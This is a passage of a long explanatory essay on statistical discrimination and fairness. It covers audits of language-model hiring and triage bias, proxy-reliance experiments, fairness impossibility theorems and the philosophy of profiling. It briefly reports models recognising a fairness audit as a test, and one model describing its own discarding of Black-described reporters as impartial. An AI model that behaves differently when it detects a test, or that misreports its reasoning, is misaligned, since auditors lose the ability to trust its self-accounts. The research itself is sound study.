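Wang, Shen and Thaler conclude that post-training amplified the role of group membership, and the odds support that. But differences between the candidates explained almost none of the base models' choices, and a model that picks nearly at random can't discriminate much. Post-training raised the weight on every qualification by between 235% and 352%. It raised the advantages of women and Black candidates by only a little more, about 400%, and the penalty for disability by less, 152%. Relative to the weight on education, those advantages hardly changed and the disability penalty fell by almost half. Much of the effect of post-training may have been to make the models use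 the résumés when choosing.

### Two patterns that resemble statistical discrimination

Wang, Shen and Thaler also found that the post-trained models gave members of all three groups more credit for the same general skills. A one-standard-deviation increase in skills raised the odds of selection by 21% for a white man without a disability, and by 38% for an otherwise identical woman. Human evaluators sometimes do this too, when they infer that someone who overcame greater obstacles to earn a credential is more able.

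The second pattern appears when candidates have no work experience. Their résumés also lack information about general skills, which appeared only in the descriptions of previous jobs. The table shows how group membership affects a candidate's odds of selection by the ten post-trained models that have a base version.

| Candidate | Both candidates have experience | Neither has experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
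| Woman, compared with a man | +16% | +8% |
| Black, compared with white | +12% | +6% |
| Disabled, compared with not disabled | −9% | −16% |

With less information, the advantages halve and the penalty nearly doubles. Phelps's formula predicts a shift in this direction if an evaluator expects less of these groups, because the group average gets more weight when the signal is weak. But an evaluator who expected less of women should rank a woman with no record below a man with no record, and the models still ranked her higher. Low expectations therefore can't fully explain the results. The models may combine them with a general preference for women and Black candidates that comes from elsewhere in post-training.

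The patterns also don't show whether any inference is correct. The candidates are invented, so nobody can check how they would have performed, and Wang, Shen and Thaler leave open whether the models' apparent beliefs about groups are accurate. Bohren and colleagues described the same identification problem for human employers.

It is also unclear how far the patterns extend to the newest models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 36 comparisons between groups and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names did get ratings 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, the same direction as in other recent audits. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank among four by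 0.11 places, at least as much as any group effect on ranking.

Vohra and Ravikiran signalled group membership only through names, while Wang, Shen and Thaler stated it outright, which a model is less likely to miss. Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 basic profiles in each domain and couldn't rule out small differences in ranking for lending and triage.

The standard audit, which uses identical résumés under different names, may reveal little about how a model ranks real applicants, whose résumés are never identical. In the same study, the models always ranked four applications equal when only the names differed. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, they answered 89% of the time that it was a test of fairness or bias. They gave the same answers when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't necessarily show that the models treat race specially.

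### Comparing the inferences with facts

To audit a model's accuracy, researchers need to know which candidate is actually better, and Castleman and colleagues explain why they rarely do. Earlier studies compared the models' choices with human ratings or past hires, which can both be biased. The models may also have seen public datasets during training. Castleman and colleagues therefore built their own cases by writing a résumé that met every requirement of a real job advertisement, then removing some required qualifications or adding some preferred ones, so that one candidate was better by construction.

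Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and many of the other models did worse. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one even when they could decline to choose. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models picked Black and female candidates more often. The design assumes that group is unrelated to performance, so it can detect an invented difference but can't show whether a model has learned a real one.

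Census data include real outcomes, though for income rather than job performance. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) compared models' scores with the incomes people reported. Two models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, gave Black people lower scores than white or Asian people who were just as likely to have a high income. Most of the other models showed no such striking gap, and some base models erred in the opposite direction. All of these models are now old, but the result shows that the direction of error about the same group can depend on the model.

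More recently, researchers have asked models to answer survey questions as a person with given characteristics would, and compared the answers with those of real people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models exaggerate how much group membership determines opinions. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% in the survey and up to 67% in the models' answers.

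*Population Fidelity* (2026) found that models usually came close to the average answer but rarely reproduced the differences between groups. In 157 of the 164 combinations of models and settings it tested, giving every group the overall survey average was at least as accurate as using the model's answers. This is compatible with models exaggerating group differences, because a model can make groups differ too much and still be wrong about which ones differ. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts models with people, who tend to exaggerate real differences when they guess how other groups see things. The models' guesses were disconnected from what people in those groups actually said.

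In the terms of Bohren and colleagues, these are inaccurate beliefs about groups, and researchers found them by comparing the models with real people. The same inaccuracy may not appear in hiring, because a hiring decision is very different from an opinion survey and a model might be more accurate about workers than about attitudes to banks.

A model's answers can also be consistent with each other without being accurate. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the problem about a doctor and a nurse that Cao and colleagues had given to people. The models' conclusions nearly matched what Bayes' rule implies from their own estimates. Yet in at least 99% of trials, the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero. If that were true, whoever performed surgery would have to be the doctor,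 regardless of gender. The close match is therefore weak evidence of whether the models can use a group average correctly.

Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to judge a person who had drawn the same conclusion. The models condemned that person more strongly than human participants had. Post-training may have taught the models how people react to such inferences, whether or not it affected the inferences themselves.

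### How much should a model rely on a group-linked field?

*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) presents a way to measure whether a model relies too much on group-linked information. Wu and Xiao invented a population of patients, so they knew exactly what each piece of information predicted, and compared language models with a statistical method given the same evidence.

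In the main version, a model reads 12 numbers about each of two patients and decides whom to treat first. Eight of the numbers always help predict how ill a patient is. The other four are proxies, which tend to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The researchers set how much of the variation in risk the proxies predict, from none to about a third. The prompt never mentions the groups, but it includes 80 example patients with their risk scores, which the model can use to work out which numbers predict risk.

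To measure reliance, Wu and Xiao replace one patient's four proxies with the values the patient would have had in the other group, leaving everything else the same. If a model picks the patient 40% of the time before the change and 61% after, its reliance is 21 percentage points. They then make the same replacement for a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples. The regression starts from the assumption that each number probably has a modest effect, then adjusts those effects to fit the examples.

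When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero. The average was about 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. All four models therefore treated the hidden groups differently based on numbers that contained no information about illness.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more and more predictive, until the regression's reliance reached 23 points. If a language model's reliance rose as much as the regression's, its slope would be 1. Pooled over Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the slope was 0.05, so the models' reliance rose by only about one point over the whole range. GPT-5.6 Terra's results varied more between runs. When the researchers repeated its test, they got a slope of 0.28, with a wide margin of error.

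DeepSeek's results show why the comparison matters. Its reliance on the proxies was 24 points when the correct amount was zero, and 21 points when the correct amount was about 23. An ordinary audit would report nearly the same result both times, because it records only whether changing the proxies changes the decision. But the reliance was almost entirely error in the first case, and it was about right in the second only because the evidence happened to justify what the model was already doing.

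Part of the excess arises because the models seem to treat higher numbers as greater need. Wu and Xiao divided each uninformative proxy into four categories and showed them either as "level 1" to "level 4" or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Both formats carried the same information, and the regression's reliance was −5 points with either.

| Model | Reliance with ordered levels | Reliance with arbitrary codes |
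| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |

All four models relied more on the ordered version, though DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. Real records contain many ordered fields, such as income bands, credit tiers and neighbourhood deprivation scores. If such a field correlates with group membership, a model that treats every higher level as worse will disadvantage or favour a group even if it has learned nothing about that group.

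Reliance also depended on the proxies' names. When the prompt contained no examples, reliance was 7 to 21 points lower if the same numbers had social names, such as "community health index", instead of the names of biological measurements. Some of this difference may come from caution learned in post-training, and some from the meaning of the words, because a healthier community suggests less need. With the 80 examples, Claude's reliance under the social names rose from about −1 to 19 points, and again nothing in the data justified it.

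Wu and Xiao also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 real hospital records and had it choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and source of admission, neither of which affected the risk scores. Replacing them with values typical of the other racial group moved Claude's choices by only 0.2 points, close to the regression's 1.3. This fits the result with the arbitrary codes, since these categories also have no natural order.

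The researchers then checked whether Claude could respond to a patient's insurer at all. They changed the insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private company, to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. They gave Medicaid enough weight in the risk scores to justify a shift of 10.4 points, but Claude's choices shifted by 40.3 points, about four times as much. The test used one model and one deliberately strong contrast, so it doesn't show that such a large overreaction is typical.

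The regression had an advantage because it used the correct linear form and the correct noise level for the examples. The experiment also tests what models learn from examples in a prompt, which may differ from what they would learn from further training on thousands of outcomes. But it is directly relevant to a firm that pastes some staff records into a prompt and asks for a ranking. That firm would not get the faithful learner that Phelps's formula describes, and would come much closer by running a simple regression on the same records.

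Checking accuracy would not reliably reveal the problem either. In one condition with 12 fields, the models' accuracy differed by only about two points, while their reliance on the proxies differed by almost 17.

### When a model discards what someone says

Post-training can also make a model ignore relevant evidence. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a guessing game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. One urn holds mostly red chips, and the other holds mostly blue chips in the same proportion. Somebody chooses an urn, and a reporter draws a chip from it and announces the colour. The model has to say how likely the report is to be true, then use it to guess which urn was chosen.

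Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and both urns are equally likely at first. If the reporter always tells the truth, a report of "red" raises the chance of the red urn to 70%. If the reporter is truthful 80% of the time, as in the experiment, the report raises it to 62%. If the model estimates that the reporter is truthful 50% of the time, the report leaves the chance at 50%.

Arnold and colleagues varied only the description of the reporter, such as "a Black male professor" or "a white elementary school girl". Models often gave a reliability of exactly 50% but almost never one slightly above it, so the 50% answer seems to be a separate decision not to assess the person, not just strong distrust. The table shows how often each model gave exactly 50% at the highest reasoning effort tested. The last column shows the difference in average reliability over all sessions, on a scale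 from 0 to 1, and is negative where the average was lower for reporters described as Black.

| Model | Discarded, Black-described | Discarded, white-described | Difference in average reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% | 9% | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 33% | +0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 29% | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | +0.05 |

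The large gap occurs in GPT-5.6 Luna and shrinks to 34% against 13% at low reasoning effort. With Terra at low effort, white-described reporters fared worse, at 47% against 35%, so the models show no general tendency to ignore Black people. When Luna did assess a Black-described reporter, it gave them slightly more credit than a white-described one (0.85 against 0.81), so an audit that left out the discarded reports would conclude that the model favoured Black reporters.

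Luna's written explanations often describe the decision as impartial. In one case it wrote that race, gender and profession had no effect on its assessment of a Black male professor, and then gave him 50%. The behaviour also depends on particular words. In English, the explanations mentioned identity in 65% of the cases where Luna discarded a report from someone described as "Black". In Spanish, the OpenAI models' explanations never mentioned it for *negro*, but did in 70% of such cases for *afrodescendiente*.

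Two obvious corrections made matters worse. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, running at low effort, that reports are not always accurate, it discarded 72% of reports from people described as Black and 37% from people described as white. When they told it to treat the description of the person as irrelevant, it discarded between 63% and 93% of each group's reports.

Repeated feedback worked better. The researchers had the same reporter make 12 reports, scored the model's estimate of the reporter's reliability each time, and revealed whether the report was true. OpenAI's models and Claude Sonnet began by discarding most reports from everyone, then moved towards the correct reliability of 80% as the reporter's record grew. In four of five configurations, the gap between reporters described as Black and those described as white fell below 0.02 by the last rounds. Scoring the estimates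 without revealing whether the reports were true usually made the models discard more.

The remedy works for the same reason that nine tests work better than one in the earlier hiring example. It is harder to use in hiring because a firm usually makes only one decision about each applicant.

### Falling back on equal treatment

A model can also be wrong about groups by denying differences that exist. Most fairness tests can't detect this. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups the same. It also introduced eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them the same in the other half.

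Four of the sets are *descriptive*, meaning their answers depend on facts. One question is whether white or Black people were overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020. Others concern religion, asylum and cases where American law permits different treatment. The other four sets are *normative*, meaning their answers depend on values the researchers state. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation. Only the descriptive sets test whether a model is accurate about groups.

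The researchers calculate two scores. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model answers correctly. *Contextual awareness* falls when the model distinguishes between groups it should treat equally. If a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 700 questions and wrongly does so in 300 that call for equal treatment, its contextual awareness is 700/(700 + 300), or 0.7. A model that always answers "no difference" has a difference awareness of zero, although it would do well on many older benchmarks.

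Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling the models to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in almost every case, including on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say after this instruction that neither sex was.

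This kind of error can hurt the group that the instruction is meant to protect. In the earlier example of biased references, an accurate model used group membership to correct for the bias against group B. A model that treats the groups as the same can't make that correction.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models often know about the relevant differences but, instead of working out whether a difference matters in the case at hand, apply the easier rule that everyone should get equal treatment. Zhang and colleagues had each model first decide whether the case called for equal or different treatment, and then answer the question. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and four normative sets, even though one competing method showed the model two solved examples from the same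 set.

They also searched seven open models for neurons associated with each kind of answer. Switching off the neurons linked to recognising differences lowered difference awareness by 17% on average, and switching off those linked to equal treatment lowered the share of correct answers in equal-treatment cases by 35%. With no neurons switched off, the equal-treatment neurons were the more active set in over 70% of cases in six of the seven models, which fits the idea that models default to equal treatment.

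The two-stage results fit it less well. Half of the cases called for different treatment, but in the first stage Llama-3-8B put at least 98% of all cases in that category, and most of the other models' decisions were also badly unbalanced. On two of the four sets, replacing the first-stage decisions with correct or deliberately wrong ones made little difference to the final answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from merely encouraging the models to distinguish between groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues had found that such encouragement raises difference awareness but lowers contextual awareness.

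Zhang and colleagues left out the factual questions to separate reasoning from knowledge. Their results therefore concern models' answers about when groups *should* be treated differently, and someone who rejects affirmative action would consider some of the "wrong" answers right. The evidence that pushing models towards equal treatment makes them less accurate about groups comes from the descriptive questions, asked of models that are now about two years old.

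## Can one decision rule be accurate and fair to every group?

Suppose the customer-support firm has a model that is right on average for every combination of test score and group. The director asks the engineers for hiring decisions that are "accurate and fair to both groups". The engineers have to turn "fair" into something they can measure, but the most common measures conflict with each other.

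### Three ways to compare the groups

For simplicity, assume every applicant would do either well or badly in the job, and the firm hires everyone the model predicts will do well. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would do well.

*Equal selection rates* means that the firm hires the same share of each group.

*Equal error rates* means that the firm is equally likely to misjudge people who would perform equally well, whichever group they belong to. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would do badly whom the firm hires. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would do well whom the firm rejects.

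*Equal predictive value* means that the same share of hires from each group perform well. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV).

Equal predictive value resembles calibration, but it combines everyone above the cutoff, whereas calibration compares people with the same score. Suppose the firm hires anyone with at least a 50% chance of doing well. Half of those it hires from group A have a 90% chance and half have a 60% chance, so 75% of them do well. If a fifth of those it hires from group B have a 90% chance and the rest have a 60% chance, 66% of them do well. The predictive values differ even though the scores are calibrated. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration guarantees equal predictive value when there are only two possible scores.

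The measures also need different data. The firm can calculate selection rates from its own decisions, and predictive value from the people it hired. To find the false negative rate, it would have to know how rejected applicants would have performed on the job. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that many legal and professional frameworks use equal selection rates, while equal error rates require reliable outcome data that are often unavailable.

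### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed the conflict with a single equation. If a group's base rate is p, the share of the whole group that the firm rightly hires is p(1 − FNR), and the share it wrongly hires is (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of predictive value, the ratio of wrong hires to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

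FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and both groups have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants who would do well | 500 | 200 |
| Hired, and would do well | 400 | 160 |
| Hired, but would do badly | 100 | 40 |
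| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

A weak applicant from group A is four times as likely to get a job as a weak applicant from group B. The firm could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but only by rejecting 80% of the strong applicants from group A. If it instead gave group B group A's error rates, it would hire 160 people from group B who would do well and 160 who would do badly, and the group's PPV would fall to 50%.

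Equal error rates also rule out equal selection rates here. If both error rates are 20% in both groups, the firm hires 50% of group A and 32% of group B. In general, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). The selection gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if strong and weak applicants are equally likely to be hired.

Chouldechova wrote in response to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased against Black defendants because, among people who didn't reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

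Both were broadly right about the figures. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With those base rates, a tool with equal predictive value and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because the tool also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova estimated that matching the false positive rates while keeping predictive value equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

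Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem that applies to scores and doesn't depend on a cutoff. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect: the scores are calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

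Let h be the average score of people who have the outcome and l the average score of those who don't. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, so p = ph + (1 − p)l. If h is 0.8 and l is 0.2, the only base rate that satisfies this equation is 50%, so two groups with those averages must both have it. Every other pair of averages also allows only one base rate, unless h is 1 and l is 0, in which case the scores are perfect predictions and any base rate works. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

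A firm can't create the first exception by editing its data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study that resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then had parity on the usual measures, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) shows that calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates at a particular cutoff, so the theorem is easy to overstate. Suppose half of group A score 80% and half score 20%, while 40% of group B score 67% and the rest score 11%. The base rates are then 50% and 33%. If the firm hires everyone above 50%, the false positive and false negative rates are both 20% in each group, although the positive predictive value is 80% in group A and 67% in group B.

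### What error rates depend on

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. A gap in error rates between groups therefore may not mean that a model is less accurate for one group or applies a stricter standard to it.

One of their examples concerns policing. Suppose 1,000 defendants from one group wouldn't reoffend, and a court detains 300 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. The police then start arresting members of the group for minor drug crimes. This brings 500 more low-risk people before the court, which releases them all. If none of them reoffends, the false positive rate falls to 20%, although the court treats nobody better and the group is arguably worse off.

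Corbett-Davies and Goel also fitted a model of violent reoffending to the Broward County data, in which the recorded rate was 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. The model ranked people about equally well within each group. Yet if a court detained everyone with a risk above 25%, the false positive rate would be much higher for Black defendants. The least harmful way to equalise the rates would be to use a cutoff of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (One sentence in the 2018 paper reverses these figures, but the discussion that follows fits only this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants who were nearly twice as risky. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from those releases.

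The court could also equalise the false positive rates by using less accurate predictions. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants, the rates became equal once those scores were barely better than chance. Blurring moves each Black defendant's score towards the group's average, which is below the cutoff, so the court detains fewer of them, and those it does detain are no longer the riskiest.

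They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and applying the same cutoff to everyone. Using group membership can benefit the group concerned. For example, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that ignores gender overestimates the risk from women.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that calibration alone doesn't make a decision rule fair. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. In one neighbourhood, half the applicants have a 95% chance and half have a 45% chance. If the bank looks only at the neighbourhood, it scores everyone there at 70% and lends to nobody. The scores are calibrated, but the bank has refused good borrowers by ignoring what distinguishes them from their neighbours. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the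 illegal practice of denying loans to minority areas.

Their case for a single cutoff assumes that a given mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects, and they accept that different cutoffs are sometimes justified. A single cutoff also doesn't resolve the complaint of people wrongly labelled high-risk. Chouldechova calculated what happens when that label brings a harsher penalty. If it adds a year in prison and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points, people who wouldn't reoffend serve an average of 0.2 years longer in one group than in the other. This is true even if the rates differ only because risk is distributed differently in the two groups.

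### Are the measures requirements of fairness?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for an obviously fair predictor and checks which fairness measures it violates. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the labelled chance as its score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

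Suppose 12 people in room A have coins labeled with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins labeled 12.5%. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 60% and 10 have coins labeled 40%. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled, half the people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
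| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated, but every other measure in the table that depends on the predictions differs between the rooms. The impossibility theorems can't explain these differences, because the base rates are equal. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. It treats nobody differently because of their room, and no other predictor would do as well. Hedden considers eleven proposed criteria and concludes that all of them except calibration are unnecessary for fairness, although violating one of those ten can be evidence that something else is unfair.

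Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that most real predictions are contentious because they rely on data about similar people, as when a hiring model assesses an applicant. The example leaves this out, since the prediction about each person uses only that person's coin. They argue that a fairness measure may be unnecessary in the example and still be necessary for predictions based on similar people.

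This objection is serious in the firm's case because the firm's model makes inferences from similar people. Hedden partly answers it by taking any calibrated model of real behaviour, such as loan repayment, and randomly assigning the people it scores to rooms. Error rates can still differ between the rooms without anyone being wronged because of their room. But Hedden acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how people behave. The example shows that unequal error rates aren't always unfair, but it doesn't settle whether they are unfair between the groups people worry about.

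Others doubt that even calibration is necessary for fairness. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that people don't usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and finds no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Calibration also depends on how one divides people. Suppose everyone gets a score of 50%, but the true rate is 60% for men in group A and women in group B, and 40% for everyone else. If the four categories are the same size, the scores are calibrated by gender and by group, but wrong for every combination of the two.

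Hedden's last variation comes closest to statistical discrimination. The coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A have a 10% chance of heads and all those in room B have a 30% chance. Predictions can be calibrated only if they judge people by their room. If fairness requires both calibration and ignoring a person's group, it is impossible to be fair here, and Hedden would be inclined to give up the second requirement.

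### When does fairness cost accuracy?

The impossibility theorems show that fairness measures conflict, but not how much accuracy a rule loses by satisfying a given measure. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) study that question for one family of measures in *Algorithm Design*. They calculate each group's average error, and call a rule more accurate if it lowers both errors and fairer if it narrows the gap between them. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* consists of the pairs of group errors that no available rule can improve in both respects. Its shape depends on the information the rule can use.

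Suppose a lender knows only whether an applicant has moved house often. Among high-income applicants, frequent movers are usually good borrowers, because they move for better jobs. Among low-income applicants, they are usually bad borrowers, because they move after evictions. If each pattern holds 75% of the time, and half of each group are frequent movers, a lender who approves only frequent movers is wrong about 25% of high-income applicants and 75% of low-income ones. Approving only the others reverses the figures. Liang and colleagues call such information *group-balanced*, because the best rule for each group gives that group a lower error rate than the other group.

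If the lender also learns each applicant's income group, the error falls to 25% in both groups. The resulting rule is fairer and more accurate overall than either earlier rule. With group-balanced information, fairness can never justify a rule that increases both groups' errors, because a better rule is always available.

Information is *group-skewed* if one group has a lower error rate than the other even under the rule that minimizes the other group's errors. In one example, half the people in each group are qualified, and a test classifies everyone in group A correctly but gets 40% of group B wrong. If the decision rule can't use group membership, the only way to equalize the error rates is to ignore the test, which raises both to 50%. Someone who cares about equality above all would ignore the test, while someone who cares most about the worse-off group would use it.

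A firm that chooses the rule and cares only about accuracy will use any helpful information it gets. A regulator who puts equality first would therefore ban this test if the firm can't use group membership. If the firm can use group membership, the regulator could have 40% of group A's results reported wrongly and leave group B's alone. Both groups would then have a 40% error rate, which is better for both than a ban. But compared with using the test normally, this makes group A worse off without helping group B.

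Liang and colleagues studied regulators who value both accuracy and a smaller gap in errors between groups. They proved that, under a mild condition, withholding group membership is worse for every such regulator if and only if the other information is group-balanced. If that information is group-skewed, at least one such regulator loses nothing by withholding group membership. The result assumes that the regulator can blur information differently for each group, and it doesn't cover people who object to judging by group regardless of the errors.

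### Choosing a measure

The right fairness measure may depend on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who wouldn't have offended, and calibration for a risk score that a doctor interprets. Hiring doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because false positives harm the firm while false negatives harm strong applicants.

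Better evidence makes the choice less important. If the firm could raise the predictive value to 95% and lower the false negative rate to 5% in both groups, the false positive rates in the first table would fall from 20% and 5% to 5% and 1.25%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 15 points to 3.75. But the firm would still select 50% of one group and 20% of the other, just as extra tests left the groups' hiring rates unequal in the earlier example.

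"Be accurate and fair" is therefore an incomplete instruction until somebody chooses a measure of fairness, and the theorems don't determine which one to choose. If the director leaves the choice open and the engineers train only for accuracy, the training will in effect favour calibration, as the bound by Liu and colleagues implies. They also proved that a model moves further from equal error rates and equal average scores as it approaches the best possible accuracy.

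## Can it be wrong to act on an accurate group inference?

Suppose the customer-support firm has one vacancy and two applicants, who both scored 70 on its test. The model predicts a skill of 65 for the applicant from group A and 60 for the applicant from group B, so the firm hires the applicant from group A. Under the earlier assumptions about skill and test noise, the firm hires the better worker in 69% of such pairs. In the other 31%, it turns down the better worker because of how other members of group B performed. The prediction is as good as the evidence allows, but philosophers disagree about whether the rejected applicant still has a complaint and, if so, what it is.

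### All prediction generalises

Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* describes an ambitious woman who has never considered leaving work to raise children. Her employer hesitates to promote her because more women than men leave for that reason. She might reply that he should judge her and not her group, but he can't predict anything about her without generalising. Even if he uses her degree or her last review, he is relying on how other people with similar degrees and reviews turned out. Frederick Schauer defended generalisation along these lines in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. If he is right, generalising can't be what is wrong with the firm's model, and the firm should ask how accurate the inference is and what happens when people act on it.

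In *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser apply this approach to the police. They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes more often, and that the police prevent more crime for the same cost and disruption if they stop members of those groups more often. They see no case for profiling if either assumption is false, but argue that if both are true, profiling can be justified in a range of cases without being unfair or violating anyone's rights. They also think that much of the hurt people feel at profiling comes from wider racism, which would remain if the police stopped profiling.

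Annabelle Lever objected that if racism causes much of the crime, the people who benefit from racism should bear the burden of preventing it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, she argued that the police could search people at random, and that anyone who thinks a search is a small burden should be willing to undergo one. The firm could similarly toss a coin between applicants with equal scores. Each such hire would be, on average, 2.5 points less skilled than if the firm had followed the model. A defender of the model can answer that the firm's customers would bear part of that loss, though they may have had nothing to do with the gap between the groups.

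Risse and Zeckhauser don't think their argument bears directly on employment. Security is a public good, so the people the police search also benefit from it, whereas a rejected applicant gains nothing from the firm's better hiring. The police also often have to decide quickly, while an employer can usually find out more about each person. Schauer himself accepted limits on generalising by sex, because he thought that people tend to exaggerate and overuse such generalisations, and that the law compensates by requiring people to underuse them. That reason is weaker for a model whose predictions the firm has checked against outcomes.

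### Treating people as individuals

The rejected applicant might say that the firm failed to treat her as an individual. Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), separates two meanings of that phrase. It can mean deciding case by case with detailed information, as when a city tests each dog for safety instead of banning certain breeds. It can also mean respecting a person, which Eidelson argues is a matter of respecting her autonomy, her capacity to shape her own life. This kind of respect requires a decision-maker to give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of the choices that made her who she is. It doesn't require ignoring any true and relevant fact, including her race.

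By this standard, the firm may have done nothing wrong. Its model gives the test score half the weight because the test is too imprecise to justify more. If the firm has no other evidence of what the applicants have made of themselves, it can use the group average for the rest. It would fail the standard if it left out a record showing that the applicant from group B had trained at night for this kind of work. Leaving that out would fail to respect the applicant even if including it barely improved the model's accuracy. Eidelson's own example is an employer who rejects an applicant for an old criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

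Eidelson argues that respecting people can even require drawing inferences from their race. Finding a faculty mentor shows initiative, but faculty are more likely to respond to white men who approach them. An admissions committee that ignores race and gender will therefore overrate white men's initiative and underrate everyone else's. The firm's biased references are a similar case, because a model could correct for the bias only by using the group label.

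Many people would draw the line elsewhere, between evidence about the person and statistics about a group. Liu and Liang (2020) describe the same contrast in American court rulings that refused to accept mathematical probability as "direct" evidence of what someone did. But Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in a 2011 article that evidence about a person also depends on generalisations. The firm can learn something from the score of 70 only because it knows how other people with that score performed.

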